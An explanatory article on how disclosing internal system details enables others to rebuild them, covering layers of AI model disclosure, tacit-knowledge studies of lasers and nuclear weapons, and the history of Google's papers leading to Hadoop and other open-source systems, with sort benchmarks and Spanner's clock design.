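# Publishing the internal details of AI systems: what others can rebuild from them and what they cannot

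## What can a laboratory disclose, and which parts can others rebuild?

AI developers publish the inner workings of their systems in forms such as research papers, technical reports, code and downloadable files. Other groups sometimes use this material to build similar systems. Outsiders did this earlier in ordinary computing, when they used Google's papers on its data-processing systems to write Hadoop, a free counterpart. AI researchers call the spread of models, code, data and methods between groups *diffusion*. Publication lets outsiders check a developer's claims and build on its work, and it helps competitors and people with harmful aims in the same way. How much it helps depends on how much of the developer's know-how (everything it takes to make a system work, written down or not) the material contains, and on what the recipient already has.

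### How a language model is made

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very large formula for predicting text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, and training consists of finding good values for them. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the weights start at random and a training program feeds the model a huge body of text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program compares this forecast with the token that follows, then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the forecast. After enough text the model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. The developer trains it to do so in *post-training*, using smaller and more carefully chosen material, such as sample answers by human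 writers, people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. Much of a model's safety behaviour, such as refusing to help with certain crimes, comes from this stage. The developer then runs the finished model for users on clusters of specialised chips.

### The layers of disclosure

A developer can disclose each part of this process separately, and each disclosure leaves a follower with different work to do.

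| Layer | What it contains | What a follower must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| That a result is possible | A demonstration, a test score, a product on sale | A design and everything below it |
| Design | The structure of the network, its size, the main formulas | A recipe, code, data, computing power, skilled engineers, trial and error |
| Training recipe | The data mixture, settings, order of steps and fixes | Code, data, computing power, and engineers who can adapt the settings |
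| Code | Programs that prepare the data and spread training over many chips | Data, computing power, compatible chips, people who can debug the programs |
| Data | The training text, and the human judgements behind post-training | Computing power, code, a recipe, skilled engineers |
| Weights | The finished numbers | Hardware and engineers to run the model; for a successor model, most of the layers above |
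| Operating experience | What staff learned from failed runs, breakdowns and users | For whatever the staff did not write down: their help, or the same mistakes over again |

Developers do not have to disclose the layers in this order. Some release weights but not the data or training code, while others publish a design without weights.

A language model's design can fit into a few pages of formulas, but training the model also takes a recipe. The recipe includes the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the proportions of web pages, books and code in the data, and what to do when the model's error suddenly jumps during a costly run. Developers work out many of these details by trying alternatives on smaller models. Others who lack them must pay for similar trials or guess.

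Unlike the other things a laboratory can disclose, weights are the product itself rather than instructions for making it. A follower who has them can skip training and its cost. Running the model still takes hardware, though much less than training does. At two bytes per weight, a model with 175 billion weights, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, fills 350 gigabytes, more than four times the memory of the best single AI chip of 2022. The follower cannot easily work out from the weights what data and settings produced them, and those matter to anyone who wants to build the next model.

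### Codified and tacit knowledge

Operating experience is the hardest layer to write down. Sociologists of science have long distinguished between codified and tacit knowledge. *Codified* (or explicit) knowledge is know-how that someone can put into words, symbols or code and that a stranger can then use. *Tacit* knowledge, an idea that goes back to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, is know-how that people hold through practice and that documents do not fully convey. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's definition, in *Knowing Machines*, covers knowledge that nobody has yet formulated completely and also, "perhaps", knowledge that nobody could. These are very different obstacles for a follower, and most of the argument about tacit knowledge is about which one applies in a given case.

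The classic field study, Collins (1974), *The TEA Set*, traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure when other groups had not got much beyond half that pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in early 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. It was neither large nor expensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he interviewed members of all of them. He later interviewed members of the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come.

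Several people he spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded did so through visits, telephone calls and exchanges of staff with a group that already had a working laser. Often one visit was not enough. Two people described failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

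Secrecy is part of the explanation. Collins thought scientists published the early articles to claim priority and for little else, and one scientist told him that he gave visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But some of the gaps arose because the source laboratories did not themselves know which details mattered. One of them handed over the equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A receiving laboratory found the job impossible. Another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

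In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons design depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that if a whole generation stopped practising it, later designers would have to reinvent part of it and could not simply copy. The study, which is also a chapter of MacKenzie's book, draws on wartime history, interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of the weapons laboratories, and the record of how the technology spread.

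In 1943 the physicists at Los Alamos, the American wartime laboratory, had the basic idea of the bomb and much of the relevant physics. Some expected the rest to be easy once the nuclear material arrived. An early plan for the laboratory provided for eighteen physicists, twenty assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, many working on practical engineering problems that the planners had not foreseen. Decades later, American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they told the two sociologists that designing weapons still took a good deal of judgement. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put the whole craft into a classified textbook and failed, because the subject was "too dynamic".

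The attempts to copy the bomb are the part of this history most relevant to publication. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb. They set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, later maintained that his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments, although he had an obvious interest in giving the spies less credit. Britain had an even better start, since some twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and several of them helped write a manual from memory. The British project still took five years, needed far more staff than planned, and changed the design twice, so the result was no longer a copy.

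These durations prove less than they seem to. Apart from a second American laboratory, every follower also had to produce its own nuclear material, which was a huge industrial task, and some had fewer resources than the Americans. As MacKenzie concedes, nobody can separate the time that design took from the time that everything else took. The designers' testimony has a weakness as well: many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and an appeal to irreplaceable judgement served that cause. (The minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, which helps.)

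### Does the barrier last?

The main objection to both studies is that a determined follower can rediscover tacit knowledge, and that the people who hold it can often write down more of it than they have so far.

Both studies contain evidence for this. Collins noted that a British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of the laser, so independent invention was clearly possible. He also mentioned a later, unusually detailed article with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group was trying to build from it when he wrote, but the group began by telephoning the authors, and it changed the electrode material after the call. In the nuclear case, the followers did succeed. As far as MacKenzie could establish, every foreign programme's first test worked, which he accepts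 as evidence against a strong version of his own thesis. Machines have also taken over some of the skilled work, and calculations that once occupied rooms of people now run on a computer that anyone can buy. In the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi allowed that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

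Buying equipment does not remove the need for skill, though. Iraq bought a great deal of specialised machinery and collected the open literature, but still had no weapon by 1991. Its chief weakness was a shortage of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also closed off its easier source of material, so the case does not isolate the effect of skill. Writing things down also takes deliberate work. The anthropologist Gusterson (2005) described American weapons scientists who could no longer run tests and were trying to train successors on simulations and make sense of test data that had been in filing cabinets since the 1950s and 1960s.

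So the objection is right that tacit knowledge is not a permanent barrier, but rebuilding without it can still be slow and expensive. The delay can be long even for a measurement with no military value. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reported that Western scientists did not repeat certain Russian measurements of sapphire crystals until 1999, some twenty years after the originals. He attributed at least part of the delay to missing know-how.

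How far this carries over to AI is uncertain. Code and weights can be copied exactly, whereas no two castings for a bomb or electrodes for a laser are quite alike. A good software library also helps an AI team in roughly the way purchased machinery helps an engineer. But someone still has to judge why a training run is going wrong, and a follower's chips and data will rarely match the developer's.

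### Four routes to a follower

Know-how can reach a follower without any developer meaning to pass it on. Ben Cottier, in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022, distinguished four mechanisms:

- **Open publication.** The original developers make the model, code, data or method public, or allow someone else to.
- **Replication.** Another group trains a model from random weights with the same design as an existing one and reaches nearly the same performance. Cottier set the limit at a difference of 2% on the same tests, and called the figure somewhat arbitrary.
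- **Incremental research.** A group makes a relatively small change to an existing method and obtains a result that is as good or better.
- **Multiple discovery.** Two groups arrive at the same idea or result independently.

Cottier left theft and leaks by staff out of the study because they did not seem to have mattered in his cases. The list includes multiple discovery, even though nothing passes directly from one group to the other, because it affects how much difference a publication makes. If a rival was about to find the same thing anyway, as the French and British laser builders nearly were, not publishing would have gained the first group only a few months.

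It is better to treat "replicable" as a statement about how much money and time a particular follower would need, though writers often treat it as a yes-or-no property of the knowledge itself. One British laboratory found the laser electrodes impossible to make, while another could make them with templates and a file. Money can also partly substitute for skill. Cottier roughly estimated in 2022 that a group with about $2 million for computing could replicate GPT-3 only with the talent and hardware of the top three to seven AI laboratories. By the same estimate, a group with about $10 million could afford more failed attempts and would need only around four people with two years' relevant experience between them.

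## How did papers on internal computing systems lead to open-source versions?

In 2003 and 2004 Google engineers published papers on two systems the company used to store and process its copy of the web, but they released no code for either. By the middle of 2005 two programmers outside Google had written open-source versions of both, whose code anyone could read, use and change. With Yahoo's backing, this software became Hadoop.

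### What the two papers disclosed

Both systems spread work over large numbers of cheap computers, which break down often. Cutting and Baldeschwieler (2007) calculated in *Meet Hadoop* that one computer reading 50 megabytes a second needs 23 days to read 100 terabytes, while a thousand computers sharing the work need 33 minutes. But if each computer fails once in three years on average, a cluster of a thousand has a failure about once a day.

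*The Google File System* (Ghemawat, Gobioff and Leung, 2003) explained how Google stored files on clusters of this kind. The Google File System (GFS) cuts each file into chunks of 64 megabytes and normally keeps three copies of every chunk on different machines. One machine, the master, holds an index of where the copies are. To read the data 150 megabytes into a file, a program calculates that it lies in the third chunk, gets the addresses of the copies from the master, and reads directly from one of those machines. The data never passes through the master, so one master can serve a whole cluster. Its index of chunks is also small, at less than 64 bytes per chunk. That is about a millionth of the size of the data, so the index for 300 terabytes fits into roughly 300 megabytes of memory. When a machine fails, the master arranges new copies of its chunks from the surviving ones.

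*MapReduce* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2004) described a library for running computations on such a cluster. The user writes two short functions, *map* and *reduce*. The *map* function turns a piece of the input into key-value pairs. The library groups the pairs that share a key, and the *reduce* function combines their values into a result. The library also divides the input, assigns the work to machines, moves data between them and recovers from breakdowns.

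Counting words is the standard example. Suppose the input is nine words long and three machines each process a piece. The map function produces the pair (word, 1) for every word.

| Machine | Its piece of the text | Pairs from the map function |
|---|---|---|
| A | the cat sat | (the, 1), (cat, 1), (sat, 1) |
| B | the dog sat | (the, 1), (dog, 1), (sat, 1) |
| C | the cat ran | (the, 1), (cat, 1), (ran, 1) |

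Each machine keeps its pairs on its own disk. The library then divides the words between two reduce tasks, say A to M for machine A and N to Z for machine B. Google's version used a formula that spreads the keys more evenly than an alphabetical split does. Machine A fetches the pairs for its words from all three disks and adds up their counts to get cat 2, dog 1. Machine B does the same and gets ran 1, sat 2, the 3.

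Suppose machine C breaks down after finishing its map task but before the others have fetched its pairs. A master program, which keeps track of the whole job, regularly checks on every machine. When C stops replying, the master marks C's piece of the text as not done and gives it to machine A, which can read it because GFS has other copies. Machine A produces the same three pairs, the reduce tasks fetch them from A, and the totals come out the same. If machine B had failed after finishing its reduce task, no machine would have had to repeat that task, because its results are stored in GFS and not on B's own disk.

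Dean and Ghemawat tried this on a much larger job, sorting about a terabyte of data. When they deliberately killed 200 of 1,746 worker programs a few minutes into the run, the sort took 933 seconds instead of 891. To deal with machines that slow down without failing, the master starts second copies of the unfinished tasks near the end of a job and accepts whichever copy finishes first. Without these copies, the same sort took 44% longer.

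The engineers published some working settings and a little operating experience along with the design. The settings included the chunk size and typical numbers of tasks for a cluster of 2,000 machines. The engineers also described some of their mistakes. Ghemawat and colleagues had at first kept a permanent record of chunk locations on the master, but found it much simpler for the master to request them from the other machines at each startup. They also described how hundreds of machines once tried to start the same small program at the same time and overloaded the few that stored it. The only complete program in the MapReduce paper was a word count that runs on top of the library, not the library itself.

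### From Nutch to Hadoop

Doug Cutting, who had written the widely used search library Lucene, and Mike Cafarella were by then building Nutch, an open-source web search engine they had started in 2002. According to O'Reilly's *Meet Hadoop*, they estimated that an index of a billion pages would cost about $500,000 in hardware and $30,000 a month to run. Their crawler and search system worked, but it could not scale to the whole web. Cutting recalled in InformationWeek's *Hadoop At 10* that running it took many manual steps and that when a machine failed, its data was lost.

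The GFS paper described a solution to the storage half of this problem. Cutting and Cafarella used it as their specification and spent most of 2004 writing a version in Java, according to BigDATAwire (2015). Google's engineers presented the MapReduce paper that December. Nutch had a working version of MapReduce early in 2005, and by the middle of the year all its main algorithms ran on the two new systems. Cutting (2006) reported in *Scalable Computing with Hadoop* that the conversion took two weeks. The code became smaller and simpler. Collections of more than 100 million pages had been impractical before, but he now thought that several billion should be possible.

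In his *Foreword* (2009) to a book on Hadoop, Cutting wrote that he and one other person, working half-time, had got Nutch "limping along on 20 machines". Handling the web required thousands of machines, and he concluded that this was too big a job for the two of them.

Yahoo had run into the same problem independently. Owen O'Malley, a Yahoo engineer, told the story in a note in *A Brief History of Apache Hadoop*. Yahoo's program for mapping the links between web pages ran on a system called Dreadnaught, which had grown from 20 machines to 600 and could not grow further without a complete redesign. Baldeschwieler formed a small team to write a replacement, and it too modelled its prototype on Google's papers, so two groups were rebuilding the same systems at once. In January 2006 Yahoo hired Cutting, and a month later it dropped its own prototype and adopted his code. Cutting's version was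 already running a real application, though only on 20 machines. It was also already open source, which made it easier to get permission from Yahoo's lawyers to work in the open.

In February 2006 the developers split the storage and processing software off from Nutch and named it Hadoop. (BigDATAwire's *Happy Birthday, Hadoop* (2016) dates Yahoo's first production cluster to 28 January 2006, but O'Malley, who was on the team, says even the first research cluster came some months later.) In 2008 Yahoo announced that a Hadoop cluster with 10,000 processor cores was producing its search index.

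Two part-time programmers with the papers could build a version of the software that worked on a small cluster. Making it dependable enough for a large search company took far more work and a large company's money, and that version arrived more than four years after the first paper. Yahoo put over 300 person-years into Hadoop and related projects between 2006 and 2011, according to the book *Hadoop Blueprints*. Cutting told Noyes (2014), in *How a little open source project came to dominate big data*, that he and Cafarella "got so far", and that tens of Yahoo engineers then needed several more years to make the software stable.

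By 2008 Facebook and the music site Last.fm were using Hadoop too. The New York Times rented 100 machines from Amazon and used Hadoop to convert four terabytes of scanned newspaper archives into PDF files in less than a day. Outsiders also added much that was in neither paper. *The Modern Data Architecture* (Khurana and Le Dem, 2018) described a collection of tools much larger than the two original components, in which newer engines such as Spark had made MapReduce less important.

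### How often the pattern repeated

Open-source versions also followed several later papers on internal systems. For each open version, the table gives the date of the first public code or the start of the public project, usually years before the software was dependable.

| Original and date of paper | Open version | Who built it | Had the builders worked on the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFS (2003) and MapReduce (2004), Google | Hadoop, 2006, from Nutch code of 2004–05 | Cutting and Cafarella, then Yahoo | No |
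| Bigtable (2006), Google's database for very large tables | HBase, 2007 | Cafarella, then engineers at Powerset, a search start-up | No |
| Dynamo (2007), Amazon's store for data that must always be available | Cassandra, 2008 | Facebook | In part: Avinash Lakshman was an author of both |
| Dremel (2010), Google's system for fast queries on huge data sets | Drill, 2012 | A project led by MapR, a company that sold Hadoop software | None of the Dremel paper's authors took part |
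| Spanner (2012), Google's database spread across the world | CockroachDB, 2014 | Three former Google engineers | Not on Spanner, but two had worked on Google's storage systems |

In each case, the first public code appeared within about two years of the paper, but the cases are not equally good evidence that a paper is enough to rebuild a system. One of Dynamo's designers worked on Cassandra at Facebook, and Cassandra also borrowed its way of organising data from Bigtable. CockroachDB's founders had worked at Google and knew how it built such systems. For Hadoop, HBase and Drill, people without that experience of the original worked mainly from the published design. HBase was not independent of Hadoop, though, since it ran on Hadoop's file system and the two projects shared some developers. In July 2007 Cutting and Baldeschwieler still described HBase as "pre-alpha", meaning too unfinished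 even for early testing. Drill did not reach version 1.0 until 2015, and CockroachDB until 2017.

The table also lists only papers that led to open-source versions. Companies have published descriptions of many other internal systems that nobody rebuilt, so the table cannot show how likely a given paper is to lead to an open version.

### Why a paper was enough

Cutting thought the design had been the missing part. He told Noyes that before the papers, a programmer had to build a special-purpose system for each task that ran on many machines, while Google had a general one. He wrote in his foreword that once the papers were out, "the route became clear".

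Few of the individual ideas were new. Dean and Ghemawat took map and reduce from the much older programming language Lisp, and they acknowledged earlier systems that reran slow or failed tasks. The database researchers David DeWitt and Michael Stonebraker called MapReduce "a major step backwards" and thought its supporters were ignoring what database research had learned. Yahoo's engineers had also arrived at something similar independently, since most of the work they ran on Dreadnaught already fell into pairs of steps that matched map and reduce. Google's engineers added a particular choice among these ideas and evidence that it worked on more than a thousand machines, so a small team could stop comparing designs and start writing code. Without the papers, an open version would probably have looked different and come later, though nobody can say how much later.

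A follower could also afford to run the design. Google's machines were ordinary PCs with two processors, two to four gigabytes of memory and inexpensive disks. Followers didn't have to produce a rare material first, as later nuclear weapons programs did. Spanner was a partial exception, because Google ran it with special clocks. The same software could run on 20 machines or on thousands, so the Nutch developers could start with the machines they had and leave the expensive large-scale work to Yahoo.

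Yahoo had the same problem, as did many other companies, so it had a reason to fund Hadoop. Cutting had expected the users to be "mostly people building text search engines" and was surprised to find insurers, banks and oil companies among them. Cafarella said he and Cutting had deliberately picked a licence that made it easy for companies to contribute. He did not think Hadoop would have become a big success without large investments from Yahoo and other firms.

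Mistakes were also easy to find. A word count has one right answer, which a developer can work out on a single machine and compare with the system's output. Dean and Ghemawat had stated exactly what a correct version should do. If the map and reduce functions always give the same output for the same input, a run with breakdowns must produce the same result as an uninterrupted run on one machine. Developers could test this by switching off a computer halfway through a job. Such tests reveal wrong answers more easily than slowness or faults that appear only on thousands of machines, which is one reason a design that two people could follow still needed years of further engineering.

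### What Google lost by publishing without code

Google's staff had argued over whether to publish the MapReduce paper. According to Edward Z. Yang's profile of Jeff Dean in *ACM XRDS*, a student magazine, some feared that it would help competitors. It did help Yahoo, a rival in web search, which became Hadoop's biggest contributor. But Google kept a long lead. Dean and Ghemawat had written the first version of MapReduce in February 2003, five years before Yahoo announced that Hadoop was producing its search index.

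Publishing the papers later created a problem for Google that had little to do with search. Programmers outside Google learned to use Hadoop and HBase and wrote their own software to work with them. Google itself helped teach Hadoop by joining IBM in 2007 to offer university courses on it, as KMWorld's *MapReduce, Chubby and Hadoop* noted. When Google later began selling other companies access to its own systems through its cloud business, the customers were used to Hadoop and HBase.

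Rajat Monga, who led the team behind TensorFlow, Google's software library for building and training neural networks, described the result in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Rajat Monga*. Google had Bigtable, "the original thing", but was offering HBase's interface on top of it. An interface is the set of commands other programs use to work with a system, so customers whose programs already used HBase's commands could move to Bigtable without rewriting them all. Monga thought HBase was not as good, "but that's what everybody's used to". He was hardly a neutral judge of quality, but his point about the interface does not depend on which system was better. Google could still sell Bigtable, but it had lost the chance to decide how everyone else's software would connect to it.

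Monga gave this experience as one of two reasons for releasing TensorFlow's code in November 2015. The other was that the team already published its research and built on other people's, so sharing software seemed the next step. He said the idea came from Dean, and by late 2014, a few months into the work, the team thought a release was very likely. Outsiders could already use machine-learning libraries from universities, such as Theano and Torch. If Google had published another paper but kept the code private, one of these libraries or a reimplementation of Google's system might have become the standard, and Google would again have had to adapt to it.

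Google gave different reasons at the time. Dean and Monga (2015) wrote in the announcement, *TensorFlow*, that the company's previous library, DistBelief, was so closely tied to Google's internal systems that sharing research code with outsiders was "nearly impossible". Fortune (2015) quoted the company's hope that researchers and hobbyists would exchange ideas faster "through working code rather than just research papers". Neither statement mentions Hadoop or Google's cloud business, but companies seldom announce a wish to set the standard, so the omission is only weak evidence against Monga's later account. The Hadoop experience probably strengthened the case for a release, but the team also had a practical reason to want code it could share.

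### Kubernetes

Google wrote the public version of its cluster-management software itself, rather than leaving outsiders to build one from a paper. Its internal system, Borg, decides which of Google's machines runs which program. Borg starts more than two billion containers a week, according to iTnews' *How Google backed an open source winner*. (A container is a package that holds a program together with the files it needs.) In the summer of 2013, a few employees proposed writing an open-source version. One of them, McLuckie (2016), described the objection in *From Google to the world*. Borg was one of Google's most important competitive advantages, and the company did not even talk about it to outsiders. The new system, Kubernetes, "almost wasn't even open source", Noble wrote in *How Open Source Enabled Kubernetes' Success* after an interview with another of the founders.

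Google launched Kubernetes in the summer of 2014 but did not publish its full paper on Borg until 2015. According to The Next Platform, Google had already published a paper in October 2013 on Omega, a later and more flexible addition to Borg, and a talk the following month had revealed something about Borg as well. Google's own engineers wrote Kubernetes, so nobody had to reconstruct it from these disclosures.

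The main difference between Kubernetes and Hadoop is that people who had worked on Google's internal system also built the public one. Kubernetes was new code, and Borg's code stayed inside Google, but the Kubernetes design lead, Brian Grant, had been Borg's technical lead and had founded Omega. He and his colleagues could use what they had learned from running Borg, including lessons nobody had written down, while Cutting and Cafarella had only the papers when they built Hadoop. Unlike with Hadoop, Google also chose the interface, and Kubernetes became a standard way for companies to run software on clusters.

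## What did the systems papers fail to pass on?

Hadoop followed the published design of Google's MapReduce but ran more slowly. A sorting contest gives a rough measure of the difference. Competitors sort 100-byte records, most of which have to travel from one machine's disk across the network to another's, so a slow part anywhere in the system slows the whole sort. A committee of past winners and colleagues of Jim Gray, who ran the contest until 2007, keeps the official records on the Sort Benchmark website.

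### The terabyte sort

In July 2008 one of Yahoo's Hadoop clusters sorted a terabyte in 209 seconds. The previous record was 297 seconds, and no open-source program had won before, according to Apache Hadoop's *Hadoop Wins Terabyte Sort Benchmark* (2008). In November, Google's *Sorting 1PB with MapReduce* (2008) announced a time of 68 seconds under the same rules. Yahoo had used 910 machines and Google 1,000, which gives these speeds per machine:

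- Hadoop: 1,000,000 MB ÷ (209 s × 910 machines) ≈ 5.3 MB per second
- Google: 1,000,000 MB ÷ (68 s × 1,000 machines) ≈ 14.7 MB per second

James Hamilton, an engineer then at Microsoft, thought extra disks could explain most of this. Yahoo's machines had four disks each, or 3,640 in all. Google did not publish a disk count for the terabyte run, so Hamilton (2008), in *Google MapReduce Wins TeraSort*, assumed twelve per machine, as in a larger Google sort that used 48,000 disks on 4,000 machines. He multiplied disks by seconds and got 761,000 disk-seconds for Hadoop and 816,000 for Google. A lower number is better, so these figures put Hadoop slightly ahead, although Hamilton read them as a 7% advantage for Google. The result depends heavily on the assumed disk count. With eleven disks per machine the two systems would be about level, and with four Google would have used its disks nearly three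 times as efficiently.

Even if twelve is right, disks cannot explain everything, because Hadoop soon got much faster without more of them. In 2009 Yahoo sorted a terabyte in 62 seconds on 1,460 machines. That is 11 MB per second per machine, twice the speed of the year before, and each machine still had four disks. *Winning a 60 Second Dash with a Yellow Elephant*, by Murthy and O'Malley, two of the engineers, lists the reasons. Some of the gain came from a network with 2.5 times the capacity, and much of the rest came from small fixes. In 2008 Hadoop had needed 40 seconds just to start all its reduce tasks. The engineers made it start tasks faster, rewrote the code that moves data from map tasks to reduce tasks, and compressed the data on the way. They also spent most of a week tracing lost records to a bug in the Java software that Hadoop ran on, a problem that Google's papers could not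 have covered.

A later result from the University of California, San Diego suggests that both systems had a lot of room for improvement. In 2011 the university's TritonSort program sorted 100 terabytes on 52 machines with sixteen disks each. It handled 14.5 MB per second per disk, against 1.3 for Hadoop in 2008 and about 1.2 for Google, using Hamilton's disk count. TritonSort was designed to get the most out of each disk, and the 2008 systems sorted only one terabyte, a short job in which starting up takes a large share of the time. Still, a tenfold difference is too large for either 2008 system to have been near the limit of its disks.

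### The gap over time

The last column of the table divides the amount of data by the time and the number of machines.

| System | Data | Machines | Disks per machine | Time | MB per second per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadoop, July 2008 | 1 TB | 910 | 4 | 209 s | 5.3 |
| Google, November 2008 | 1 TB | 1,000 | 12 (assumed) | 68 s | 14.7 |
| Hadoop, 2009 | 1 TB | 1,460 | 4 | 62 s | 11.0 |
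| Google, November 2008 | 1,000 TB | 4,000 | 12 | 6 h 2 min | 11.5 |
| Hadoop, 2009 | 1,000 TB | 3,658 | 4 | 16 h 15 min | 4.7 |
| Google, 2011 | 1,000 TB | 8,000 | not published | 33 min | 63 |
| Hadoop, 2013 | 102.5 TB | 2,100 | 12 | 72 min | 11.3 |
| Spark, 2014 | 1,000 TB | 190 | solid-state drives | 3 h 54 min | 375 |

Hadoop nearly caught up with Google on the terabyte sort, but on the petabyte (1,000 terabytes) sort Google's machines were about 2.5 times as fast. Per disk, Google was a little slower, at 1.0 MB per second to Hadoop's 1.2, though it wrote three copies of the output and Hadoop wrote two.

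The petabyte runs also give the clearest example of know-how that a paper left out. Hadoop started second copies of slow tasks, as the MapReduce paper had described, but one slow machine still delayed the end of its petabyte sort, and the last reduce tasks took 80 minutes. Murthy and O'Malley wrote that Hadoop's rule for deciding when to start a second copy "helps, but is not good enough". Google's engineers named much better handling of slow tasks as a key technique in their petabyte sort. Google had used the idea for years longer than Hadoop and had got better at applying it.

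By 2011 Google could sort a petabyte in 33 minutes. In *Sorting Petabytes with MapReduce*, Czajkowski, Dvorský and colleagues (2011) credited this significantly to improvements in MapReduce, but also in large part to Google's hardware, storage and cluster management. Outsiders could not get those other improvements from a paper about MapReduce. When Yahoo set a Hadoop record in 2013 on machines with twelve disks, its speed per machine was about the same as Google's in a 2008 petabyte sort.

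Outsiders eventually passed Google's 2011 speed per machine, but with a different design and better hardware. In 2014, Databricks, a company founded by the creators of the data-processing engine Spark, sorted a petabyte on 190 machines rented from Amazon. The machines had fast solid-state drives, but the software was also more efficient. In a shorter run, according to *World record set for 100 TB sort*, Spark's cluster had about a fifth of the disk throughput of Yahoo's 2013 cluster and sorted about the same amount of data three times as fast. Google's 2011 run was still much quicker overall, and Google's speed in 2014 is unknown. By then, renting the hardware for such a sort was cheap. *Sorting 100 TB on Google Compute Engine* reports a run that took 915 seconds on 296 of Google's cloud machines and cost $154.78.

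A copy can perform about as well as the original. UC San Diego reported that the Chinese company Baidu had reimplemented TritonSort and won a 2014 contest category with it. Baidu's version sorted 17.8 MB per second per disk, compared with 18.8 for the original in the same category. Baidu's machines were newer, which may have made up for some loss of efficiency in the copy. But sorting is a narrow task, and the contest requires entrants to describe their methods and hardware in enough detail for others to reproduce the result. The papers on GFS and MapReduce described much broader systems and did not have to meet that standard.

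### Spanner's clocks

Engineers elsewhere could understand the design of Spanner, Google's worldwide database, and still lack the equipment to run it. Spanner keeps copies of data in distant data centres. It gives every transaction, a group of reads and writes that must take effect together, a timestamp that fixes its place in the order of events. The timestamps come from clocks on different machines, which never agree exactly. Suppose a customer pays money into an account through machine A, sees the confirmation, and then places an order through machine B. If B's clock is slow, the order can get an earlier timestamp than the payment. Anyone who later looks up the database as it stood between the two timestamps will see the order but not the payment.

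*Spanner* (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2012) described Google's solution, a service called TrueTime. When a program asks for the time, TrueTime returns a range that is guaranteed to contain the true time. Each data centre has several time servers. Most have GPS receivers with their own antennas, and the rest have atomic clocks, which keep working if radio interference or a satellite fault makes GPS unusable. Every 30 seconds, each ordinary machine checks several time servers, ignores any whose time is clearly wrong, and corrects its own clock. Between checks, it assumes its clock may drift by up to 200 microseconds per second, or 6 milliseconds over 30 seconds. The delay in reaching the time servers adds about 1 millisecond, so the possible error climbs from about 1 to 7 milliseconds, then drops back at the next check.

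A transaction has to wait out this error before it commits, that is, before anyone can see its result. Take a possible error of 4 milliseconds, and count time in milliseconds from some starting point:

1. The payment reaches machine A at true time 1,000. A's clock is 3 milliseconds fast and reads 1,003, so the range is 999 to 1,007. Spanner gives the payment the latest time in the range, 1,007.
2. Spanner holds back the confirmation until even the earliest time in A's range is past 1,007. That happens when A's clock reads 1,011 and the true time is 1,008. The wait is 8 milliseconds, twice the possible error.
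3. The customer sees the confirmation, and the order reaches machine B at true time 1,009. B's clock is 3 milliseconds slow and reads 1,006, so the range is 1,002 to 1,010. The order gets the timestamp 1,010, which correctly comes after the payment.

If Spanner had used the clock readings without waiting, the payment would have received a timestamp of 1,003, and an order placed one millisecond later would have received 998.

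In Google's tests the wait took about 5 milliseconds, and Spanner can usually copy data between machines during it. Kudu, an open-source storage system, offers the same method as an option, but the method is much slower with ordinary clocks. Cloudera, which distributes Kudu, says the clock error is usually between 100 milliseconds and a second under default settings, so every transaction takes at least 200 milliseconds to two seconds. Using a local time server in one of Google's cloud data centres, Cloudera reduced the error to between 12 and 17 milliseconds.

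Google could install the clocks in its own data centres, but the developers of an open-source database cannot choose the machines their users run it on. The clocks were not especially expensive; Corbett and colleagues wrote that a time server with an atomic clock costs about as much as one with a GPS receiver. They also left most of the details of TrueTime "for another paper".

Spanner also depended on a lot of other internal software, including Google's file system and a service that manages disks. Spencer Kimball, one of the founders of Cockroach Labs, told The Next Platform that one person probably couldn't set up all these services, even at Google. His company's database, CockroachDB, follows Spanner's design but runs as a single program that needs no other services. Kimball called making it easy to install "the backbreaking work".

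### What CockroachDB does without special clocks

CockroachDB sometimes repeats a read instead of making every write wait, as Cockroach Labs' *Living without atomic clocks* (2022) explains. The database's default settings assume that no two clocks in a cluster differ by more than 500 milliseconds. Suppose a read starts on a machine whose clock shows 1,000. CockroachDB can ignore any value with a timestamp after 1,500, because no clock should be far enough ahead to give an older value that timestamp. A value with the timestamp 1,200 is ambiguous, because it may be newer than the read, or it may be older and come from a machine with a fast clock. CockroachDB then restarts the read with a timestamp just above 1,200, so that it includes the value. The limit stays at 1,500, so the ambiguous period gets shorter with each restart. One restart is usually enough, and a 2-millisecond read then takes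 4 milliseconds.

This method ensures that reads do not miss earlier writes, but CockroachDB guarantees less than Spanner about the order of transactions. Both databases are *serializable*, which means the result is the same as if the transactions had run one at a time in some order. Spanner also guarantees that this order matches real time. Jepsen (2016), an independent database tester, noted that CockroachDB does not guarantee this by default.

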